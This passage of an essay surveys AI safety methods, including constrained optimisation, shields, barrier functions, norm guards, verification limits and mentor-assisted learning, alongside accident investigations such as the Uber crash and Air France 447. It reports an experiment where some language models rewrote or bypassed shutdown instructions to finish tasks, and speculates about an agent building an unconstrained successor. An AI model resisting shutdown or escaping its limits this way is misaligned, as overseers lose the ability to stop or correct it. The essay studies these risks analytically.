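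Their solution is to make the value of shutting down depend on what the person says, and to give that instruction strict priority over the task. If the person says "shut down", no reward from the task can justify evading the instruction. This removes the trade-off, but the robot still has to recognise a shutdown instruction. Benavoli and colleagues also say that a preference with this kind of strict priority is hard to learn from data about human choices.

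### Limits on averages

Engineers more often leave the objective unchanged and restrict what the optimiser may do. One method is the constrained Markov decision process, which maximises expected reward subject to a limit on an expected cost. In the earlier hospital example, p is 0.99 for 600 patients, 0.95 for 300 and 0.70 for 100. Suppose the expected number of wrong treatments is limited to 12. Treating the whole first group would produce an expected 6. Treating the whole second group would add 15, so the system treats 120 of those patients and refers the other 180, although it has no information that distinguishes the two sets. Shakerinava and colleagues note that the best policy in such a process may have to choose at random, and may depend on the starting state.

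A heavier penalty could produce the same result in this hospital, but that result would not hold if the rewards changed. With a penalty of 29 for a wrong treatment instead of 20, the system is indifferent between treating and referring at p = 0.95, so it too could treat 120 of the 300. If a right treatment became worth 10 points instead of 1, the system with the penalty would treat the whole second group, and the expected number of wrong treatments would rise to 21, compared with 12 under the constrained system.

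The system cannot trade this limit away, but the limit applies only to the average number of wrong treatments, so bad luck could still produce 20. It also depends on p being accurate. If p is too high because the model omits a disease, the system will calculate that it has kept to 12 when the true expected number is higher.

### Shields and barrier functions

A shield removes individual actions from the optimiser's options. Its designers specify the states that the system must never enter and model what each action can lead to. They then work backwards from the forbidden states to find every action that would make a violation unavoidable, and the shield removes those actions.

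Suppose a pump gives a drug whose level in the blood must not exceed 10 units. Each dose adds 2 units in the first hour and 2 more in the second, while the body clears at least 1 unit an hour. At a level of 9, a dose could raise the level to 10, which is within the limit, but an hour later the level could reach 11 even if the pump gives nothing more. The shield therefore blocks the dose, however large the reward for giving it. At a level of 8, the same dose raises the level to at most 9 and then 10, so the shield allows it.

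The shield protects only patients who fit its model. If a patient's failing kidneys clear none of the drug, a dose given at 8 units raises the level to 10 and then 12. The shield allows the dose because neither the measured level nor the model shows anything wrong.

Control barrier functions apply a similar idea to systems that move continuously. The designer defines a quantity h that is positive when the system has room to spare and zero at the edge of safety. For a car approaching an obstacle at distance d and speed v, with maximum braking a, this could be

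h = d − v²/(2a),

which is the distance left over after an emergency stop. The controller may choose any acceleration that does not make h fall too fast, and the permitted rate shrinks to zero as h does. If h may fall each second by no more than its current value, the acceleration u has to satisfy

u ≤ a × (h/v − 1).

With a = 5 m/s² and a speed of 20 m/s, the car needs 40 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the obstacle, h is 20 and the car must not accelerate. At 50 metres, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. Within these limits, the optimiser can optimise for speed or comfort.

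On a wet road that halves the available braking, the car needs 80 metres to stop. If the controller has no information that the road is wet, it will still calculate that it has 20 metres to spare at a distance of 60 metres, when the car can no longer stop in time. No reward can override the constraint, but it takes effect at 40 metres instead of 80.

### Separating the rules from the optimiser

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose a similar separation for ethical limits. They think current AI agents compress practical goals and norms into a single opaque policy, which makes the norms hard to inspect, challenge or verify. GRACE has three modules. The Moral Module uses explicit rules, each linking a fact to a type of action it favours, to work out which types of action are permissible. The Decision-Making Module contains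 the original AI agent and chooses the most useful action of a permissible type. The Guard blocks any proposed action that isn't of a permissible type. An outside authority, such as a person or a committee, corrects the rules when the system behaves badly.

Their main example is an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The first rule protects the patient's location and no rule mentions self-harm, so the assistant does nothing. The Guard approves this because it reveals no data. The outside authority then adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy.

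Suppose the patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The rule about reporting harm conflicts with the rule about respecting the patient's wishes, and neither takes priority. Jahn and colleagues treat both actions as permissible, so the Decision-Making Module chooses between reporting the danger and respecting the request. This leaves the most serious decision to the optimiser, whereas in the earlier case the system failed to recognise a boundary that nobody had listed.

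The Guard's difficulty is determining whether a particular action belongs to a permissible type. It can reject an emergency call to a number that is not an emergency number, but Jahn and colleagues say the check will be "probabilistic at best" in some settings. They report two proof-of-concept implementations, but have not yet measured how reliably the complete system follows its norms or how much usefulness it loses.

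Sarma thinks GRACE and ordinary safety filters both confirm her thesis. She argues that an optimiser that needs a guard cannot govern itself, and that managing an instrument from outside does not make it an agent. This may be true of the optimising core. But the Guard checks actions against a list of permissible types, not an expected reward, and it blocks impermissible actions directly, which is what she asks of an alarm. She says she defines the alarm by what it does and leaves its construction open, but to exclude a separate component she has to require that the alarm be integrated into the agent, which is a condition on its construction. A hospital has to judge the whole system, including its guards. Her objection that a filter only avoids the cases on its list is more serious, and the therapy example supports it.

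### Evidence on trained limits

Developers of language models mostly rely on training and written instructions to keep a model within its limits, but these have sometimes failed in tests. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and others on several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave the models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models allowed the shutdown, but others sometimes rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instruction to finish the tasks.

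The researchers also varied where they put an instruction to allow the shutdown. The system prompt, which developers write, is supposed to take precedence over a user's message, yet most models were more likely to resist when the instruction was in the system prompt. Benavoli and colleagues explain resistance by saying that a system maximising expected utility must resist shutdown when finishing the task has the higher utility. That could explain why a model resists, but not why an instruction with more authority would have less effect. The models may have failed to recognise the instruction's priority, or they may have learned a habit unrelated to weighing rewards.

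### Whether anyone can verify a limit

A well-designed limit is of little use if nobody can establish that the system keeps to it. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that establishing this is intractable for capable AI. The paper's central theorem is that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. A single counterexample proves that a policy is not perfectly safe, but no known method can always prove quickly that one is perfectly safe.

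The proof takes any logical formula with m true-or-false variables and defines a policy that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations of values, so a fast test of safety would also be a fast test of whether a formula is always true. Computer scientists know of no such test, and most doubt that one exists.

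The proof does not depend on how the policy was produced. The same construction works for a program that an engineer wrote by hand or a manual that clerks follow line by line. Replacing optimisation with explicit norms would therefore not avoid the theorem. The theorem concerns the hardest possible policies, so it does not show that any particular system is hard to verify.

Yao extends the result to systems that may fail occasionally, and suggests that high-stakes uses need a failure rate of at most one in a billion. But the proof covers only tolerances below 1/2ᵐ, where 2ᵐ is the number of possible inputs. At a tolerance of one in a billion, m can be at most 29, so the proof applies only to systems with up to about 537 million possible inputs, which an ordinary computer could check one by one. Testers who ran three billion random inputs without a failure could be 95% confident that the failure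 rate was below one in a billion.

Random tests are much weaker evidence when something searches for the failures, as with overrated plans. Yao replies to critics of worst-case analysis that capable optimisers do search for them. This is a good reason to worry about optimisers in particular, but it concerns how often a system will reach its rare failures, not how hard it is to verify a policy.

Another of Yao's theorems does concern training, and states that the parameter settings of safe neural networks have zero volume, so training will almost never reach one. In the proof, Yao argues that an arbitrarily small change can make any safe network unsafe. But the proof treats the margin of safety as a continuous function of the parameters, so a network whose margin is larger than required stays safe under every sufficiently small change. If such a network exists, the safe settings around it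 have a positive volume. In the paper's simulation, a small but nonzero share of random linear policies (0.372% of 50,000) met a safety threshold of 1%.

Yao leaves open the possibility of systems that are safe by construction, and a simple constraint around a complicated optimiser is a modest version of this. The pump's shield has to handle only 11 whole-number drug levels, a previous dose that may or may not still be entering the blood, and a choice between dosing and waiting. An engineer can check all 44 combinations, even if the network that chooses the doses is too complicated to analyse. The check would prove that the shield blocks every dose that is dangerous according to its model, but not that the next patient's body clears one unit of the drug an hour, as the model assumes.

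## Learning when a mistake cannot be undone

Engineers could correct the pump's model by measuring how fast each patient clears the drug. A system can learn other facts only by acting, and one mistake may leave it no chance to use what it has learned.

### Why learning theory assumes that mistakes can be repaired

Theorists usually judge a learner by its regret, here the gap between its total reward and that of the best policy. They count the learner as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. A regret of √T, for example, is 1,000 after a million steps, or 0.001 per step. Most algorithms meet this standard by trying every kind of behaviour and keeping what works. That is reasonable if later rewards can make up for early losses. But in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that a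 self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

A trap is a state that the learner cannot leave and from which it can no longer reach good outcomes. Some theorists assume that there are no traps, and others assume that the learner restarts from the same point after each attempt. A third approach is to compare the learner with a policy that starts from the learner's current state. A learner in a trap then has no further regret, because no policy could do better from there.

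Kosoy (2019) observes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed to meet this last standard in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), cited in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, similarly shows that an agent certain to approach optimal behaviour in any environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

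### Two doors

Suppose a learner must go through one of two doors, and the door it chooses will lock behind it. In world A, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the right door leads to a reward of 0 at every step. In world B, the rewards are swapped. The learner has no information about which world it is in.

Let q be the probability that the learner chooses the left door. This probability is the same in both worlds, because the learner has not yet seen anything that differs between them. The best policy would earn T over T steps in either world, so the learner's expected regret is

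(1 − q)T in world A and qT in world B.

The expected regrets in the two worlds add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. A learner that tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of T/2 in both worlds, and no method has a better worst case. The learner finds out which world it is in after one step, but the door has already locked and it can't switch. If the doors did not lock, it could switch after its first reward of 0 and lose very little.

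The proof does not depend on how the learner chooses, so the limit applies equally to an optimiser, a committee and a machine that follows norms. Declining to choose helps only partly. If the learner could stay outside for a reward of 0.8 per step, its regret would be 0.2T in both worlds. This lowers the worst-case regret, but it still grows in proportion to T because, without information from another source, the learner never discovers which door is right.

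### What an advisor can add

An advisor who knows which door is right can remove the regret by answering one question. Kosoy proved a regret bound for a more general case, in which an agent can let an advisor act in its place at any decision.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, and drops any whose probability becomes very low. At regular intervals it draws one of the remaining hypotheses at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action. If one does, the agent hands the decision to the advisor.

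The advisor must never enter a trap and must have some minimum probability of taking the best action, but can otherwise be mediocre. Where every action is safe, even an advisor who acts at random is good enough for the agent to learn to do well. If the agent plans about h steps ahead, its regret grows at most in proportion to h^(3/4), and the number of decisions it hands over to the advisor grows at most in proportion to h^(1/4). Planning 10,000 times as far ahead therefore raises the limit on hand-overs only about tenfold.

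### An agent that expects the worst

Kosoy's method needs a finite list of hypotheses. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list, which can include every world a computer could simulate. The paper's agent updates the probability of each world-model by Bayes' rule. At each step it collects models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a fixed threshold, β. It then applies maxmin expected utility to these models, choosing the policy with the best worst-case score.

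Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04. An untried treatment scores 0.9 under the first three and 0 under the fourth, while a familiar treatment scores 0.5 under all of them. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first three models and chooses the untried treatment, but with β = 0.97 it considers all four and chooses the familiar one.

An agent this cautious would seldom try anything new, so it also has a mentor who can act in its place. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would score in that world. It asks the mentor to act when that score exceeds its own worst-case score by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor would score 0.7, the agent's worst case is 0.5 and the margin is equally likely to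 be any value between 0 and 2, the agent asks with a probability of 10%. It also asks whenever every policy has a worst-case score of 0.

The agent comes to ask the mentor only rarely because the models that remain plausible come to predict accurately what will happen if the agent follows its own policy. The agent's worst-case score then approaches the true value of that policy. Cohen and Hutter prove that this value is eventually at least as high as that of the mentor's policy. Once the agent has nothing to gain from the mentor, the probability of asking falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

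Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. An event is anything that a program of limited complexity can detect from the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards. With β close enough to 1, the agent will very probably never cause a given event unless an action chosen by the mentor has already caused it. The designers do not have to describe the event or know that it would be bad.

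The proof relies on the model list being large enough to include, for each event, a model that matches the true world until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until then, every observation is equally probable under this model and the true one, so the ratio of the two models' probabilities, c, stays constant. If β is high enough for the agent to keep considering the no-reward model, any action that would cause the event has a worst-case score of 0. The agent either prefers another action or, if every action scores 0, asks the mentor.

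The probability that this protection ever fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the failure probability to 1% requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while at first, which would raise the probability of the true world before the agent takes over. If that probability rose to 0.5, β = 0.999995 would be enough.

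The theorem partly resolves Fauriat's objection about incomplete lists, because this list of models covers dangers that nobody has named. But the protection ends once the mentor has caused an event, even by accident. It also doesn't cover harm that depends on something missing from the agent's history. For example, the agent might give a familiar drug to a patient with an allergy that no test has recorded.

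### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

Bayesian calculations over so many worlds are impractical, so *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses similarity between cases instead. In its model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. A risk of 0.001 per step looks small as an average, but it leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. The paper therefore requires the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

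Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any learner that asks a mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own right answer, so advice about one section gives no information about the others.

Suppose an agent takes a million steps across 10,000 sections and asks 100 questions. It has to guess in about 99% of the sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. In one version of the construction, each wrong guess reduces the chance of survival by an average of 0.000025. After nearly half a million wrong guesses, the overall chance of survival is about four in a million.

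Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. The first, local generalisation, is that the mentor's advice for one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. If the cases are a distance d apart, using the advice for one in the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, for some fixed L. The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. The class must have either a finite VC dimension, with inputs that are not too concentrated in a few places, or a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement.

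The agent gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. After choosing an action, it finds the most similar past case in which the mentor took that action. If that case is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor what to do. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights accurate. Learning from the answers keeps wrong guesses infrequent, and checking for a similar case limits the harm from each one.

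The guarantee weakens quickly as cases become more complicated. If n numbers describe each case, the bound on extra risk falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the bound on questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Over a million steps with n = 1, the bounds are 0.01 and 100,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. With n = 10, they are 0.52 and about 720,000, so the agent could ask questions on most steps and still have little assurance of safety.

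The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the method to agents that must also earn reward while their actions change the state they are in. It divides the agent's shortfall, or regret, into the part that comes from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached and the part that comes from taking worse actions than the mentor would take in the same states. Local generalisation limits how far the agent's states can drift from the mentor's, so any method with a general guarantee against catastrophe also has regret that grows more slowly than T.

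This regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state and acts separately, so it includes the full loss from entering a trap. Both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, this is about 32,000 with n = 1 and 530,000 with n = 10. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that starting with recorded cases could greatly reduce the number of questions.

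### Golden handcuffs

The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* becomes cautious by maximising ordinary expected reward under a single prior. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying something new but, under its prior, could lose a lot.

A fixed override hands control to a mentor for one step whenever the best expected score available to the agent is −1 or lower. Suppose something new has happened, and the agent gives probability p to a world in which every reward from now on is −L. Its expected score is then at most

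(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p.

The override takes effect once p reaches about 0.2% when L = 1,000, and 0.0002% when L = 1,000,000.

At random times, the agent also follows a randomly chosen mentor for a while, so that it can discover good strategies it would never try alone. These periods become less frequent but slightly longer, and they slowly take up a smaller share of the agent's time. Under the paper's schedule, an agent that counts each reward 1% less than the one before it would follow a mentor about 70% of the time around the millionth step and 26% around the billionth.

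The main performance theorem compares the agent with the best of its mentors, excluding mentors it is very unlikely to choose. For any fixed margin, the number of steps on which the agent falls short by more than that margin grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T steps, so these steps become a vanishing fraction of the total. But the theorem compares the agent and the mentor from the agent's current position, so an agent already in a trap could satisfy it. Protection against traps has to come from a separate safety theorem.

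In that theorem, K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can determine whether an event has happened. If L is at least 2^(K+C), for a fixed constant C, the optimising part of the agent never causes the event before a mentor has. The reasoning is similar to that in Cohen and Hutter's proof. The prior covers every computable world and gives more weight to those with short descriptions, so it includes worlds where rewards fall to −L as soon as a short program detects something new.

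Cohen and Hutter's guarantee can fail with a small probability that depends on the prior probability of the true world. The guarantee here has no such failure probability, but the required L doubles with every extra bit in the event's description, so an event that takes ten more bits to describe needs an L 1,024 times as large. The theoretical limit on how often the override operates also rises in proportion to L, so protection against complicated events could require much more help.

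### What the guarantees need from outside

All these methods depend on a safe mentor. If a mentor makes an irreversible mistake once in 10,000 decisions, an agent that asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of disaster from the mentor's choices alone. The performance guarantees, except in Kosoy's work, compare the agent only with its mentor. If the mentor guesses between the two doors and the agent copies the guess, the agent has no regret relative to the mentor but still loses everything half the time. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that lack a mentor who is almost always safe.

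A mentor who takes over does not have to judge the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter note that a person might not recognise that a plan leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. But the mentor must cope with the situation the agent has created. A surgeon who operates safely from the first incision may be unable to rescue an operation they take over halfway through. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* acknowledges this difficulty, since its safety guarantee is useful only if the mentors never cause a disaster themselves, even when they start from a situation that other policies created.

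The Bayesian methods also assume that the agent's list of possible worlds includes the true one. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption almost harmless by including every computable world, but the calculation then becomes intractable. The Golden Handcuffs agent is not computable. The paper suggests that neural networks might approximate it, but contains no experiments. A short list, such as Kosoy's, makes the calculation easier but may omit the true world, and the agent may then become confident in a wrong model.

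Plaut and colleagues avoid a prior over worlds, but their agent has to measure distances between cases perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

Even a working Golden Handcuffs agent would avoid good novelties as well as bad ones, so it could not reach a level of performance beyond any mentor's if reaching it counted as a new event. It might also create a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

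These proofs nevertheless show that an optimiser can be cautious about things its designers did not foresee. Cohen and Hutter's agent maximises a worst-case score, while the Golden Handcuffs agent maximises an expected score except when a mentor is in control. Sarma would probably not accept the mentor override as an alarm, because it works by comparing an expected reward with a threshold, but it still stops the optimiser from acting.

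The guarantee also depends on the mentor. At the two doors, if Cohen and Hutter's agent considers both worlds plausible, each door has a worst-case score of 0, so it asks the mentor. The agent stops because it is pessimistic, but it needs the mentor's knowledge to choose the right door. A decision-maker that stopped for some other reason would need the same help.

### When both the state and the rules are uncertain

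Plaut and colleagues also assume that the agent can see its full state. *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* considers an agent that sees only part of its state while the rules governing its movement change. Suppose a robot drifts off course because a wheel has worked loose. It can't tell whether it has misjudged its position or its wheels no longer respond as expected, because it needs to know its position to work out how the wheels respond, and vice versa. The paper calls this circular problem the epistemic trap. The robot might still escape by gathering information, so this is not a trap in the earlier sense.

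The researchers used a simulated two-legged robot trained under normal conditions. They hid some of its sensor readings, changed its dynamics by delaying its movements or making its torso heavier, and then combined the two. In one severe case, hiding readings alone reduced performance by 19%, and changing the dynamics alone reduced it by 27%. Together they reduced it by 77%, compared with 46% if the separate losses had simply added up.

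The combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses by more than 5% of normal performance in only about 13% of the 120 configurations. The proportion was about 23% with delayed movements and 9% without them. The experiments show that testing problems separately can miss a severe failure, but they do not show that the two kinds of uncertainty usually make each other worse.

The researchers also calculated a warning signal, κ, which should rise when uncertainty about the state and uncertainty about the dynamics are closely linked. It averaged 0.036 in normal conditions, 0.089 with hidden readings, 0.332 with delayed movements and 0.496 with both. In one run, sharp rises in κ came before the robot fell.

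These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because only part of κ comes from errors in predicting the robot's movements. The rest is calculated directly from the share of readings the researchers hid and the delay they imposed. A delay of one step adds 0.3, which is almost all of the 0.332. If a robot had an unexpected fault, the length of the delay would be unknown. Adding the two parts also gives a high κ when both uncertainties are large but unrelated.

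The rest of the paper proposes future work. When κ is low, the robot would pursue its task. As κ rises, it would accept less risk and increasingly favour actions that reveal how its dynamics have changed, such as shifting its weight to find the loose wheel. Formally, it would still maximise a sum of task reward and expected information, minus a penalty for risk. The researchers have not tested the complete system. The networks that predict the robot's movements stay fixed after training, so they cannot learn from its diagnostic movements. Tracking every combination of state and dynamics exactly is intractable, and the proposed benchmark does not yet exist.

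Diagnostic movements can also be dangerous. On a cliff path, shifting weight to test a wheel could send the robot over the edge. Seeking information helps if the learner already knows that some informative actions are safe, like looking through a window before choosing a door. If the window takes one step to reach, the learner loses one step's reward and then chooses correctly. But if the only way to learn what lies behind a door is to go through it, the learner still has regret of at least T/2 in one of the worlds.

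## What deployed safety-critical systems have done at the edge of their knowledge

The learning agents in these proofs are only as safe as the mentor who takes over from them. Cars, hospital software and aircraft already hand difficult cases to people, and investigators have sometimes reconstructed what happened when such a system reached the limit of its knowledge. A good investigation shows that a failure occurred and where in the system it began, but it cannot show that optimisation caused the failure, because nobody can rerun the event with a system that works differently. It also gives no failure rate, because investigators rarely report on periods when nothing went wrong.

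### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the car by adding its own sensors and software to a Volvo. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, used the car's data to establish how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

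| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
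| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal for its type. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally continues along the lane. But the software ignored past positions whenever an object's label changed. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software then treated it as stationary. Each change of label therefore removed the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted a crossing from her speed if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, but it never gave her that label.

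The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. Its stopping distance within the braking limits Uber had set works out at about 42 metres. But the software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and a rule then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this rule because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to take over if necessary, but the system did not alert her when that second began. Another rule then allowed maximum braking only if it could prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

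Even without the one-second delay, and with the braking force increasing as fast as Uber's limits allowed, the car would have reached her at about 30 mph. The failure to predict her path therefore mattered more than the delay.

The changing labels were evidence that the classification was unreliable, but the system based each prediction on only the latest label, as though it were certain. In an optimiser, even a modest probability of a pedestrian, combined with a heavy penalty for a fatal collision, would have counted in favour of slowing down. Fixed rules discarded the past positions and held back the brakes, so the case is poor evidence that comparing scores was at fault.

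The handover to the operator also failed. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. But about 19 minutes earlier, when the software warned her that it was disengaging, she had taken control three seconds later. If the car had alerted her at the first change of label, the same reaction time would have left her about two seconds to brake or steer. But labels may also have changed often for harmless objects. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators would soon have learned to ignore an alarm that sounded on every trip.

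There is some evidence about how other designs would have performed. Uber had arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off in self-driving mode, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed perfect sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is plausible, since the revised software keeps an object's past positions when its label changes. But Uber's engineers already knew the details of this accident, so the claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle a situation nobody had anticipated.

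### An alert that missed two patients in three

Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about patients who may develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its alerts are a kind of referral, because they are meant to prompt a clinician to check the patient and decide what to do.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's predictions with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The AUC, which measures how well the scores ranked patients with sepsis above the rest, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5, and the developer had reported a substantially higher figure.

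The Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In 1,000 stays with a sepsis rate of about 7%, the model would miss about 47 of the roughly 70 patients with sepsis. The researchers also found that the model was poorly calibrated, so a hospital that applied Chow's rule to the model's scores would have compared inaccurate probabilities with its threshold.

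Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers replied, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Because a model can do well by one definition and badly by the other, part of the problem was the choice of what to predict, which corresponds to an error in the objective.

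When no alert appears, staff who see only the alerts can't tell whether the low score reflects good evidence of low risk or a record with little useful information.

The model estimates a risk and does not choose between treatments, so its errors arose before any treatment was chosen. A paper checklist based on the same findings could be equally insensitive. The study also shows that people can detect this kind of failure by comparing predictions with local outcomes, as in Fauriat's example of a model that moves to a new hospital. However, this required outcomes from many patients, and the results apply to the model as it was before mid-2021, not to later versions.

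### An autopilot that did stop

Unlike the autopilot that Sarma contrasts with an alarmed pilot, the one on Air France flight 447 did not fly on when its instruments disagreed. The Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The airspeed displayed on the captain's side fell suddenly from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections.

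The aircraft was flyable when the pilots took over, and the speed on the left-hand display was correct again after 29 seconds. By then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, and never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

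The stall warning added to the confusion. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the speed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, the correct response to a stall, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Silence could mean either no stall or no valid data. A missing sepsis alert is ambiguous in the same way, but here the returning warning also made the correct action appear to cause the stall.

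The autopilot on flight 447 disconnected under a fixed rule, without comparing expected scores. The disconnection worked as a response to contradictory data, but the handover failed because the pilots received control without a clear account of what was wrong. The treat-or-refer system's threshold of 0.929 depends on referral having a known score of −0.5, but the value of the autopilot's handover depended on whether two surprised pilots could work out the problem at night, in turbulence, with unreliable displays.

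An autopilot that held the aircraft's attitude and thrust steady for 29 seconds might have saved it. But an autopilot that keeps flying after its data become unreliable could cause a different accident, and designers can't tell from one crash which policy would kill fewer people.

The French courts have also disagreed about the cause. The official investigation identified several factors, including icing and pilot error, according to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). A court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused the crash. An appeal court convicted both in May 2026, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the first court had overlooked the chain of causes behind the pilots'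 actions. The families' lawyers had argued that the companies knew about the faulty sensors and that the pilots had no training for such a failure at high altitude. Both companies said they would appeal.

### Hundreds of cars with the same question

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but that a surge of confirmation requests created a backlog, and the resulting delays added to congestion.

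Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. There were few problems until about 5 p.m., when requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the whole period, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest required someone to collect the car. Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops unrelated to traffic signals.

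*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The city accepts that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

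A simple calculation shows how sensible requests for help can cause this kind of failure. In an invented example, 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 50 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits seven and a half minutes. One car's request hardly affects the others on an ordinary day, but in the power cut many cars had the same doubt at once, and each new request made the others wait longer.

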